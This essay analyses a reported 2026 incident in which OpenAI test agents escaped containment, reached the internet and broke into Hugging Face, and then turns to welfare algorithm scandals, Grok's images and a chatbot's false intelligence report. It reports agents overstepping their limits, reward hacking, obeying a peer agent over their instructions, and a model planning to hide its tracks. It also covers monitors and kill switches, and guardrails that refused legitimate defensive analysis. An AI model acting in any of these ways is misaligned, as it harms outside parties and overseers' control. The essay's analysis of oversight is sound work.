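In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher and hacker, called OpenAI's July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He wrote elsewhere that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have drafted his press release. Parts of the statement support his reading. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and stressed its models' state-of-the-art abilities. It said it had brought Hugging Face into its "trusted access" programme for security teams and encouraged other defenders to apply. Klonick calls this a sales funnel and an example of criti-hype, and she notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

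Casey Newton replied to this kind of argument in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked one of its partners, the company had failed to notice for days, and law enforcement was involved. He doubts that any publicity could be worth that. (Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.)

Newton refutes the claim, which he had heard from Bluesky users, that OpenAI staged or welcomed the attack. Hutchins did not make that claim. He mainly complained that OpenAI had been "completely reckless", with weak containment and too little monitoring, and had then used the result for marketing. Klonick also says she does not think OpenAI arranged the breach. Newton concedes that the company might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability, so the three disagree less than their headlines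 suggest.

OpenAI's later conduct is harder to explain as publicity. It paused part of its training after the incident, and on 26 August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Alexander took the pause as evidence against the hype theory, but said he would change his mind if OpenAI turned out to have had other reasons for it. The August report also contains a good deal that a company seeking publicity would leave out.

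### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

OpenAI's technical report gives dates for the warnings:

- **26 May.** Around this date an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and to a message board, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the test.
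- **5 July.** After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and made repairs over two days.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

The agents were back on the internet the next day and inside Hugging Face's systems four days after the restart. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. This is plausible, but it would be another failure, because the responders on 27 June had already identified the board and the information evidently did not reach those leaders. OpenAI's blog post of 26 August says that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, which is closer to an admission of fault than the "could have" in its technical report of the same day.

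Nguyen and colleagues present these events as a 64-day sequence of failures, from 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI found and shut down the last running copy of the research model. Most of the sequence is accurate, but in their entry for 27 June they say that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board. Wijk and colleagues, who did the count, date that traffic to a later board that the agents set up on 8 July. The decision of 27 June still looks poor, but the staff who made it had much less information than the timeline implies.

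The missing monitors matter at least as much as any of these decisions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had studied the incident to improve its monitors' ability to catch this behaviour.

### What the models had learned

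The case for misalignment rests on separate facts about training. OpenAI reviewed the records and found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computer systems had increased during one of the research model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Some of this behaviour earned rewards. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar conduct more likely.

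Agents sometimes described the problem in writing and continued anyway. One wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized", then went back to looking for a solution. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board, it treated that as permission. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the agents that had already been on the board for some hours before the attack joined in, even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their task. The agents seemed to expect the research to be generally useful, and they tended to help their peers.

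A few agents refused to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the activity "clearly unethical." Their refusals make it harder to argue that the agents had no way to tell an attack from an exercise.

Nguyen and colleagues would object to saying that the agents "knew" anything, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produces its behaviour. But the argument for misalignment doesn't depend on machine knowledge. The agents' written reasoning correctly described the act before they carried it out, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

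The design of the test made matters worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and many of these were probably impossible. Yet these tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Compared task by task, the unsolved ones came up far more often:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times

Agents seldom looked for help when their tasks were solvable. Those with hopeless tasks had been trained to persist, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to end up on the board.

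Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to get answers, because they believed it would disqualify answers obtained by cheating. Many agents had already worked out the answer to their task from public material. OpenAI's version of the test included no check for cheating, so the agents could not have gained a point by breaking into another company.

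Wijk and colleagues give the best independent evidence available, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material. They also had so much text to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the warnings were outside their remit. Their report can therefore provide detailed support for the misalignment interpretation but almost no evidence about negligence, so it is not a full account of the causes.

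### How both can be the cause

The intrusion required both the models' behaviour and OpenAI's decisions, so evidence that one contributed is not evidence that the other didn't. If OpenAI had stopped its tests on 27 June, or had not restarted them on 7 July, these agents would not have attacked Hugging Face that month, even though the models would have had the same tendencies. The weak test environment would also have harmed nobody if the models had given up on impossible tasks and kept to their instructions.

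OpenAI reports that it trained the research model during the weeks when agents had an unauthorised message board and internet access. An internal team had seen signs of both in late May. If someone had acted on those signs, OpenAI might have closed the board before more training rewarded its use. The missed warnings probably allowed the attack and, to some extent, helped produce the behaviour behind it.

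One of OpenAI's later experiments fits both interpretations. When researchers gave a model the standard instructions and software that customers get, its tendency to break into other systems during the test fell by more than a factor of 100. A critic of the company can say that OpenAI left out an easy precaution, while someone worried about misalignment can say that the model had the tendency all along and only the instructions were restraining it.

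When a disaster had several necessary conditions, people tend to call "the cause" the one they think someone should have changed. Calling the intrusion negligence or misalignment is therefore partly a judgement about responsibility, though the choice also has practical consequences.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that carelessness at OpenAI was not the whole story and that better-run companies are also at risk. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that a model had tried to break into the institute's own test systems, again to find answers to an impossible test. Alexander describes a similar case at Anthropic, where the model Claude Mythos came across an answer key and its internal processing showed signs of planning to cover its tracks. These cases don't excuse OpenAI, but they suggest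 that replacing its managers would not have removed the problem.

Calling the models "rogue" could also matter in court. Nguyen and colleagues fear that the word will serve as an excuse, and in a criminal case it might. Hutchins points out that the offence is knowingly hacking a computer, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. In a negligence suit the same language could hurt the company, because stronger evidence that the models were prone to this behaviour would mean OpenAI owed more care. Negligence depends largely on what a reasonable firm would have foreseen, and OpenAI could hardly call a July escape unforeseeable after watching its agents escape in May and June.

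Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, made nearly this argument in July. The National (2026) quotes him comparing OpenAI to a chemical company whose product eats through its container and spills into the neighbourhood. He said people would demand accountability and stronger safeguards rather than marvel at the chemical. Newton takes a similar position in Platformer, arguing that the laboratories are responsible for what their models do and do not fully control those models, and the August evidence supports both claims.

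### A power to switch models off

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to address the fear of a rogue AI. According to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. Companies would have to report incidents and build the means to comply with such orders. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the triggers as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Klonick adds that the bill covers companies with $500 million in AI revenue and that penalties could reach $20 million a day.

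Klonick considers this the wrong remedy. A kill switch deals with a machine that is too powerful, which is how OpenAI described its problem, but does little about a company that cuts corners. She also warns that rules are hard to undo even when they work poorly, and cites website cookie notices.

The dates mostly support her. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, but OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, so an off switch would not have helped before then. However, OpenAI took until 29 July to find the last running copy of the research model, and it is only now building tools to halt tests across the whole company. A legal duty to have a working off switch would therefore have been of some use.

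Klonick is less convincing when she suggests that OpenAI's dramatic account of the incident steered politicians towards this remedy. The text of the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI explained it. The publicity therefore did not inspire the idea, though it may have drawn attention to the bill.

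Congress has not passed the bill. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, before the next Congress starts in January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

OpenAI's measures follow from its "warning shot" interpretation and address both causes. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognizing a broken task and stopping. These measures closely match the failures of May to July, but they are voluntary and depend heavily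 on how staff respond to alarms, as the June decision showed.

### Audits, reporting and liability

The critics who blame negligence want rules that apply inside AI labs. Klonick's proposals include mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies test and contain their models, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. She notes that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, and this breach began with such a model. An outside auditor who could see the alarm of 27 June might well have asked why the test was still running.

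Part of this agenda was already before Congress. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a new draft of a bill that would limit state AI laws. Astral Codex Ten reports that the bill would require developers to publish safety cases (reasoned arguments that a system is safe enough), report critical incidents and submit to audits. Alexander, who fears misaligned AI, welcomed the draft, although its requirements look much like what Klonick wants.

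The Tech Policy Press contributor's proposal to treat advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity would be a bigger change. American courts apply strict liability to such activities, which include blasting with explosives. Under that rule, a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its model was unpredictable, so much of the dispute about causes would no longer affect compensation. The drawback is that a careful developer would pay as much for a given accident as a careless one, although it should have fewer accidents.

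### Open models for defenders

Enthusiasts saw a different remedy in the same events, which was to give defenders open tools. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, the models' guardrails misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The chip company Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, and over 40 companies and other bodies joined, promising to share open tools for defence. Newton regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort against limits on open models.

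The refusals were a real problem, and fixing them would help defenders, but the evidence does not support the larger claim that an open model beat a closed one. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that the Chinese model only helped reconstruct the attack from records and did not identify the attacker. However, he exaggerates when he says that the agents got everything they wanted and then left. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents never learned how to fool the scorer, and that Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

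Hugging Face has an interest in this interpretation because its business depends heavily on open models. Delangue also asked OpenAI for $100 million to help his company's community build defences. By November Nvidia, which founded the alliance, had announced plans to acquire Hugging Face, according to a company post that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

In Alexander's summary, the economist Tyler Cowen drew some comfort from how little damage the agents did. Alexander compares this to a patient who is reassured after a cancer diagnosis because his first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison assumes that the danger will grow. Cowen need not accept that, but the models' hacking ability has been growing quickly.

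### The official inquiries

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) called for a congressional investigation on 30 July. By early November, several investigations were under way in Congress and elsewhere, and none had published findings.

- **The Senate.** A subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley is investigating OpenAI. Hawley announced the inquiry as one into both the hacking and the existential risk of AI products.
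- **The Federal Trade Commission.** CBS News reported in October 2026, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency had confirmed demanding documents from both companies over possible breaches of consumer protection law. Axios reported later that month that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.
- **The states.** Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a coalition of attorneys general and by those of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. California has served a subpoena, and Florida has asked a court for a temporary injunction.
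- **The European Union.** The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report published on 4 December. It had already asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

Nguyen and colleagues complain that people keep talking about rogue agents when they discuss the American inquiries in public. But the Federal Trade Commission usually asks whether a company deceived its customers or treated them unfairly, and it can answer that from emails, alarms and test records without deciding what a model was trying to do.

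The EU's AI Act may not cover the incident because it happened during testing. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies to this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act would cover GPT-5.6 Sol as a product but not the tests in which it helped to attack another company.

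## Why welfare algorithm scandals are rarely counted as misalignment

AI ethics researchers regard welfare algorithm scandals as central, but catastrophic-risk advocates seldom mention them. In two of the best-documented cases, a Dutch tax department used software to rank benefit applications by risk, and an Australian welfare department used software that assumed people earned the same amount every fortnight and billed them for the overpayments this implied. These schemes harmed far more people than the Hugging Face intrusion did. But their software did not evade its operators' controls, as OpenAI's agents did when they found another route to the internet after staff blocked the first.

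### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. A department of the tax administration pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimate of their income, and settles up later. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a report by a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, describes a 2004 decision that made later mistakes much harder to correct. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had recommended a hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, essentially because it wanted the department to work like a machine and thought exceptions would interfere with that.

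The department then took an "all-or-nothing" approach. If parents had failed to pay part of their own share of the childcare bill, it could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Uijlenbroek (2020), the former head of the tax administration, wrote in *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* that these demands sometimes reached tens of thousands of euros and pushed families into poverty. Officials refused about two-thirds of requests for a personal repayment plan because they judged that the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Often the parents had only reported late that the childcare had ended.

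The risk model came later, after a television programme revealed in April 2013 that a Bulgarian gang had been collecting Dutch benefits through false addresses. The department was already developing the model with the consultancy Deloitte, and officials then finished and launched it over one long weekend. A second parliamentary inquiry, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to People and the Law"), found that nobody had tested whether the model's indicators were valid or assessed the risks to privacy.

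The Dutch data protection authority explained how the model worked in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*:

1. The department trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. Training produced a scorecard with dozens of indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery.
3. Every month the model used the scorecard to give each new or changed application a risk score between 0 and 1.
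4. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, often holding back payment in the meantime. They could not see why the model had picked a case.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The authority found records of its use from March 2016 to October 2018, although the tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013. Not being Dutch raised an applicant's score but could not trigger a check on its own. The authority ruled that this use of nationality was discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two related violations.

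The junior finance minister responsible told parliament that staff had checked about 79,000 people after the model selected them between 2014 and 2019 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). That figure covers both housing and childcare benefit, and it includes everyone checked, whether or not they were wrongly accused. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented.

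It is unclear how many of the ruined families the model selected. Some of the best-known cases came from a separate anti-fraud team, which looked up risk scores for extra information but did not use the model to choose its cases. The team targeted childcare providers it suspected, and the department then stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents before investigating them individually. The Tweede Kamer inquiry of 2024 could not reconstruct how the model worked, because the finance ministry supplied only two of the model's training databases and no results from its runs.

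### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the official inquiry. The scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefit with their tax records. Benefit depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures covered longer periods, so the department averaged them to estimate fortnightly income.

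Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit. She truthfully reports no income while she is claiming. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, so averaging gives

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

Her 13 honest reports of no income now look like A$13,000 of undeclared income. The debt would be smaller, because benefits usually fall by only part of each dollar earned. If her full benefit was A$600 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$200 (invented figures), the department would conclude that she should have received A$200 a fortnight. It would bill her A$5,200 (13 × A$400), though she owed nothing.

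The yearly total is correct, so checking it against the tax record again would never reveal the mistake. The errors also tend to go against claimants, because people claim benefit when they are earning little, and averaging moves income from their good months into their bad ones. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, argues in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. He considers this unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

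*Accountability and justice*, which argued for a Royal Commission, estimates that Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The New Daily (2023) reports that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019 and that the government reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

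### Discrimination, suspicion and no way to object

AI ethics researchers usually criticize the welfare algorithms in these scandals for discriminating, automatically treating people as suspects, and leaving the accused with no effective appeal.

The evidence of discrimination is strong in the Dutch case. The model used nationality, but a foreigner living lawfully in the Netherlands can claim childcare benefit, so nationality alone is weak evidence of whether an application is valid. Lawful residence does matter, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted that the model had no indicator for it. The model also used the age of a person's citizen number, which shows roughly how long an immigrant has been in the country. An internal memo from 2010, about an earlier selection method, included an example scoring system that gave 10 points of risk for a foreign nationality and 30 for a Nigerian or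 Dominican one.

Income may have mattered even more than nationality. According to the 2024 inquiry, about 21% of the applications that the department ranked as riskiest under that earlier method came from people without Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Families with incomes below €20,000 submitted 82% of the riskiest applications, compared with 7% of the rest. The government said this was partly because poorer families receive the largest benefits, but conceded that it could not rule out bias. Robodebt did not need nationality data and mainly caught people with irregular work, so "discrimination" describes it less well.

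The other two complaints apply to both countries. The Dutch administrative courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, and the 2020 committee concluded that parents had never stood a chance. In Australia, Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that many tribunal decisions against averaging failed to end it. Some people could not answer the department's letters because of disability or distress. The scheme was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them extra help, but the file markers that identified them often lapsed.

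However, this interpretation can overstate the software's role in the damage. Amnesty International called its report on the Dutch affair *Xenofobe machines* ("Xenophobic Machines") and blamed the unregulated use of algorithms. The parliamentary inquiries mostly blamed the ministers and members of parliament who wrote harsh laws, the officials who enforced them, and the judges who went along. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the second inquiry, emphasized that the benefits law had put large financial risks on parents and had no hardship clause. An audit of the risk model could have found the nationality indicator but would not have found the rule that turned a small unpaid bill into a debt of tens of thousands of euros.

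### Why catastrophic-risk advocates leave them out

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes separating existential from social risks as a mainstream trend. Researchers usually distinguish them by how widely a harm spreads and whether humanity could recover from it. She cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said his worries "are different" from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

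Kasirzadeh suggests two reasons for the split. First, arguments about existential risk developed around agents that learn by pursuing rewards, and a benefits scorecard does not resemble such an agent. Second, many of the best-known writers on existential risk also hold philosophies such as longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, and some ethics researchers find these philosophies objectionable or irrelevant.

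Catastrophic-risk advocates also have better reasons than group loyalty for leaving these scandals out. Four seem relevant, though they don't apply equally well to both countries.

**The systems were simple.** This is clearly true of Robodebt, whose central error was a division anyone could do by hand. The Dutch model did learn from examples, but officials had drawn up its first indicators from their own experience. Training did not introduce nationality as an indicator. Retraining eventually showed that nationality no longer predicted errors, and the department removed it in October 2018, before the data protection authority had ruled.

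**The systems had no goals of their own.** Neither could plan, acquire resources or resist being switched off. When tribunals ruled against averaging, officials, not the software, kept the scheme going. This lack of goals is the clearest difference between these systems and the agents in the July intrusion.

**The algorithms did much as officials asked.** The department wanted to average incomes, and the software averaged them. There was hardly any misalignment in the narrow sense of a gap between what the developers intended and what the system did. The Dutch case fits less neatly, because officials designed the model to find applications with errors and then used its scores to look for fraud. But the model itself kept ranking applications as before.

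**Greater capability would not have made them more dangerous.** Catastrophic-risk advocates worry about faults that get worse as systems improve. Better income data would have made Robodebt less harmful, since accurate fortnightly figures would have cleared the woman in the example. The Dutch case is a partial exception. Under the all-or-nothing rule, parents who had missed a small payment could lose a year's benefit, and flagging them counted as a correct result. A more accurate model might therefore have ruined more families, but the added danger would have come from the law, and changing the law would have removed it.

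These reasons justify leaving both cases out of an argument about machines that develop unintended aims, but they don't show that the cases are irrelevant to AI safety more broadly.

### The case for counting them

The Australian and Dutch governments wanted to pay the right people the right amount, but both replaced that aim with something easier to measure. Training ChatGPT on users' approval made it flattering in the same way. Australia used average income in place of actual income. The Dutch tax administration borrowed a rule from its sales tax work that treated large claims as risky, and selected everyone who asked for more than €20,000 a year. A large claim may well be suspicious when a business makes it, but in a benefits system the largest payments go to the people with the lowest incomes.

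A financial target made the problem worse. In 2013 the Dutch department received €25 million for extra supervision, on condition that it saved the same amount every year by preventing unjustified payments. Its directors worked to meet that target until 2019. The 2024 inquiry concluded that business cases like this one encouraged officials to look for more fraud even where there was none. The same behaviour from a model in training would be a clear example of reward hacking.

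However, the directors were the ones pursuing the target, so the comparison does not show that the software had acquired the wrong aim. The comparison may still help people understand both organisations and trained models, because it shows that they can fail in similar ways.

A second argument for counting the scandals is that automation let a few bad decisions reach hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom had little money or time to fight back. Someone who uses "misalignment" in the broad sense has no reason to exclude these scandals. But Robodebt relied on averaging people's income, which may not count as AI. Anyone who includes it must either explain why division is AI or accept that much ordinary bad administration also qualifies as misalignment.

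The third argument is that people in charge had plenty of warning. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions about its legality. In the Netherlands, civil servants told their minister in August 2013 that reclaiming the whole benefit seemed a very harsh penalty for parents who had unknowingly broken a rule. Deloitte noted in 2016 that the department was not retraining the model regularly and that staff did not understand its risk scores. The national ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families in 2017. This part of the story most resembles the OpenAI case, where responders saw an alarm in June and let the tests continue.

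### Harms that add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh offers a more ambitious reason to include such cases in discussions of existential risk. What she calls the decisive hypothesis is that AI destroys or permanently cripples humanity through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

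She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI has spread propaganda, weakened digital security, extended surveillance, destroyed many jobs and infringed people's rights, partly through discriminatory profiling. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments that no longer trust one another cannot organize a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

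Welfare scandals would fit into the early part of this story because they destroy trust. The 2024 inquiry committee said that some victims' trust in government was damaged beyond repair, and *Accountability and justice* reports that Robodebt made people less willing to deal with public services. If enough institutions lost the public's trust, a country might cope less well with an emergency.

One objection Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but the objection is about recovery, and the world economy recovered. To support her hypothesis, Kasirzadeh needs to explain why the collapse in her scenario would be permanent, but the scenario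 mostly assumes that it would be.

The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage, since it is more realistic than a story about a single machine and encourages people to monitor for warning signs. Her reply would be more persuasive if she could say what level of damage should worry them, but she leaves setting thresholds to later work and calls for simulations to test the idea. For now, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

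The two welfare scandals also fit the hypothesis less well than they might seem to. Both governments eventually abandoned the practices, held public inquiries and repaid or compensated people. This correction was slow and incomplete, but under the hypothesis, societies are supposed to lose the ability to correct themselves as harms accumulate. The catastrophe in Kasirzadeh's scenario also depends mostly on the cyberattack, and a fairer benefits system would do little to prevent power cuts. She acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. These objections weaken her general point, that researchers should study how harms interact instead of treating them separately, less than they weaken the claim that this route to catastrophe is as plausible as the decisive one.

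### What the scandals are evidence of

The Australian and Dutch cases are mainly evidence of how institutions behave once a system is failing, and they reveal little about how a trained model forms its aims. Australia kept averaging incomes for almost three years after the scheme had become notorious, and the Dutch approach lasted about six years after the August 2013 warning.

The Tweede Kamer committee of 2020 tried to explain the delay. Judges had upheld the practice, several ministries shared responsibility for it, and officials feared the cost, legal consequences and publicity of admitting a mistake. Ministers kept treating each complaint as an isolated case. Holmes, the judge who led the Australian inquiry, had expected to find out how a "patently unreliable" method came into use. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she says she was startled by how many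 other ways the scheme had failed the public.

Catastrophic-risk advocates have reason to take Robodebt seriously, because many of their proposals depend on people stopping a dangerous system when warning signs appear. Officials took years to stop Robodebt, even though doing so required no technical breakthrough and the system did not resist or hide what it was doing. A company or government might well take longer if it had more money at stake and the system's faults were harder to demonstrate.

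Two scandals cannot show how often institutions fail like this. Both became famous because the authorities ignored the warnings, and a department that quickly fixes a bad algorithm rarely gets a public inquiry. A fair estimate would need to include the cases where the problem was fixed early.

### Amsterdam's fairer model

One such case is Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described it in June 2025. The city tried hard to avoid the national government's mistakes. The model used 15 characteristics and left out nationality and gender. When tests showed that it still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, the developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap.

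In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications with genuine problems. The city dropped it after the pilot.

The experiment suggests that removing sensitive data, or balancing a model once on old cases, is not enough to make it fair. It also shows that an institution can set a test in advance, accept a disappointing result and stop within months. But some of the city's critics wanted more than equal error rates. A council that included welfare recipients had opposed the project for treating applicants as potential cheats, which a perfectly balanced model would also have done.

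## Incidents that brought ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates together

The Dutch and Australian welfare scandals mostly interest one camp, but a few incidents have alarmed both AI ethics researchers and catastrophic-risk advocates. Simultaneous alarm is weak evidence of unity, because two groups can condemn the same company for different reasons and want different remedies. A letter signed by both camps, joint testimony, or matching demands made separately would be stronger evidence. Three incidents meet this standard to very different degrees: Grok's sexualised images of women and children, a reported near-clash with China over a chatbot's mistake, and the intrusion into Hugging Face.

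### Grok's sexualised images

Around New Year 2026, users on X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them, usually down to a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, and some showed children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not look at users' prompts, so its total does not separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented people. Even if only 1% showed a real woman who had not consented, that would be about 30,000 images.

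X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister's office called insulting to victims. In mid-January it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and California's attorney general and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened investigations. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January. The US Senate voted to let victims sue the people who make such images.

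Both camps condemned xAI. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who studies image-based abuse, criticized X as unwilling to act, telling the BBC that it could prevent the abuse if it wanted to. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who warns that people could lose control of advanced AI, described an industry-wide trend. He told The Guardian that companies were building ever more powerful systems without adequate technical and social safeguards, and that this was starting to hurt people.

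In August 2025, months before the harm occurred, a group of consumer and child-safety organizations warned in a joint letter that xAI was close to releasing a torrent of non-consensual deepfakes. The Midas Project, which monitors whether AI companies keep their safety promises and is closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, also signed. Its director, Tyler Johnston, told Reuters in January that the group had warned of "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized". The cooperation was small in scale, but the signatories agreed on the product, the company and the danger.

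The two camps could agree more easily because they didn't have to settle what goals, if any, Grok had. It did what users asked, so it was not misaligned in the narrow sense. Musk blamed the users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Neither camp accepted that as a full answer, since xAI had built the tool and put it in a public feed.

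Catastrophic-risk advocates can still use the episode as evidence about xAI. If a company does not block an abuse that outsiders had predicted, it may not prepare for less obvious dangers either. But X restricted the feature within about two weeks once governments applied pressure, so the earlier failure looks like a lack of will. These advocates mainly fear that developers will be unable to control their systems even when they try. The Grok images are much stronger evidence for regulating AI companies than for that fear.

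### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN on 18 September about an intelligence report that had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. Summaries by the writer Kelly Hayes (2026), in *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now*, and by the newsletter author Brittiney V (2026), in *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, give roughly this sequence:

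1. An analyst at the Pacific branch of US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst believed this, then used AI again to write it up as a standard intelligence report.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
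5. Officials looked into the basis for the report, found the mistake and called off the operation.

The third step probably caused much of the harm. Readers have some doubt about a chatbot's guess when they see it in a chat window, but when the same guess is formatted as a finished report, it looks as though somebody has already checked it.

The story still depends on CNN's anonymous sources. The news agency AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) that there were four of them and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. According to Brittiney V, CNN also did not name the ship or the chatbot. Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who used the story in a Guardian article on 1 October, acknowledged that other major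 outlets had not verified it.

Several sources gave CNN consistent accounts, so something close to this probably happened. The claim that it "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but China would still have had to choose to fight.

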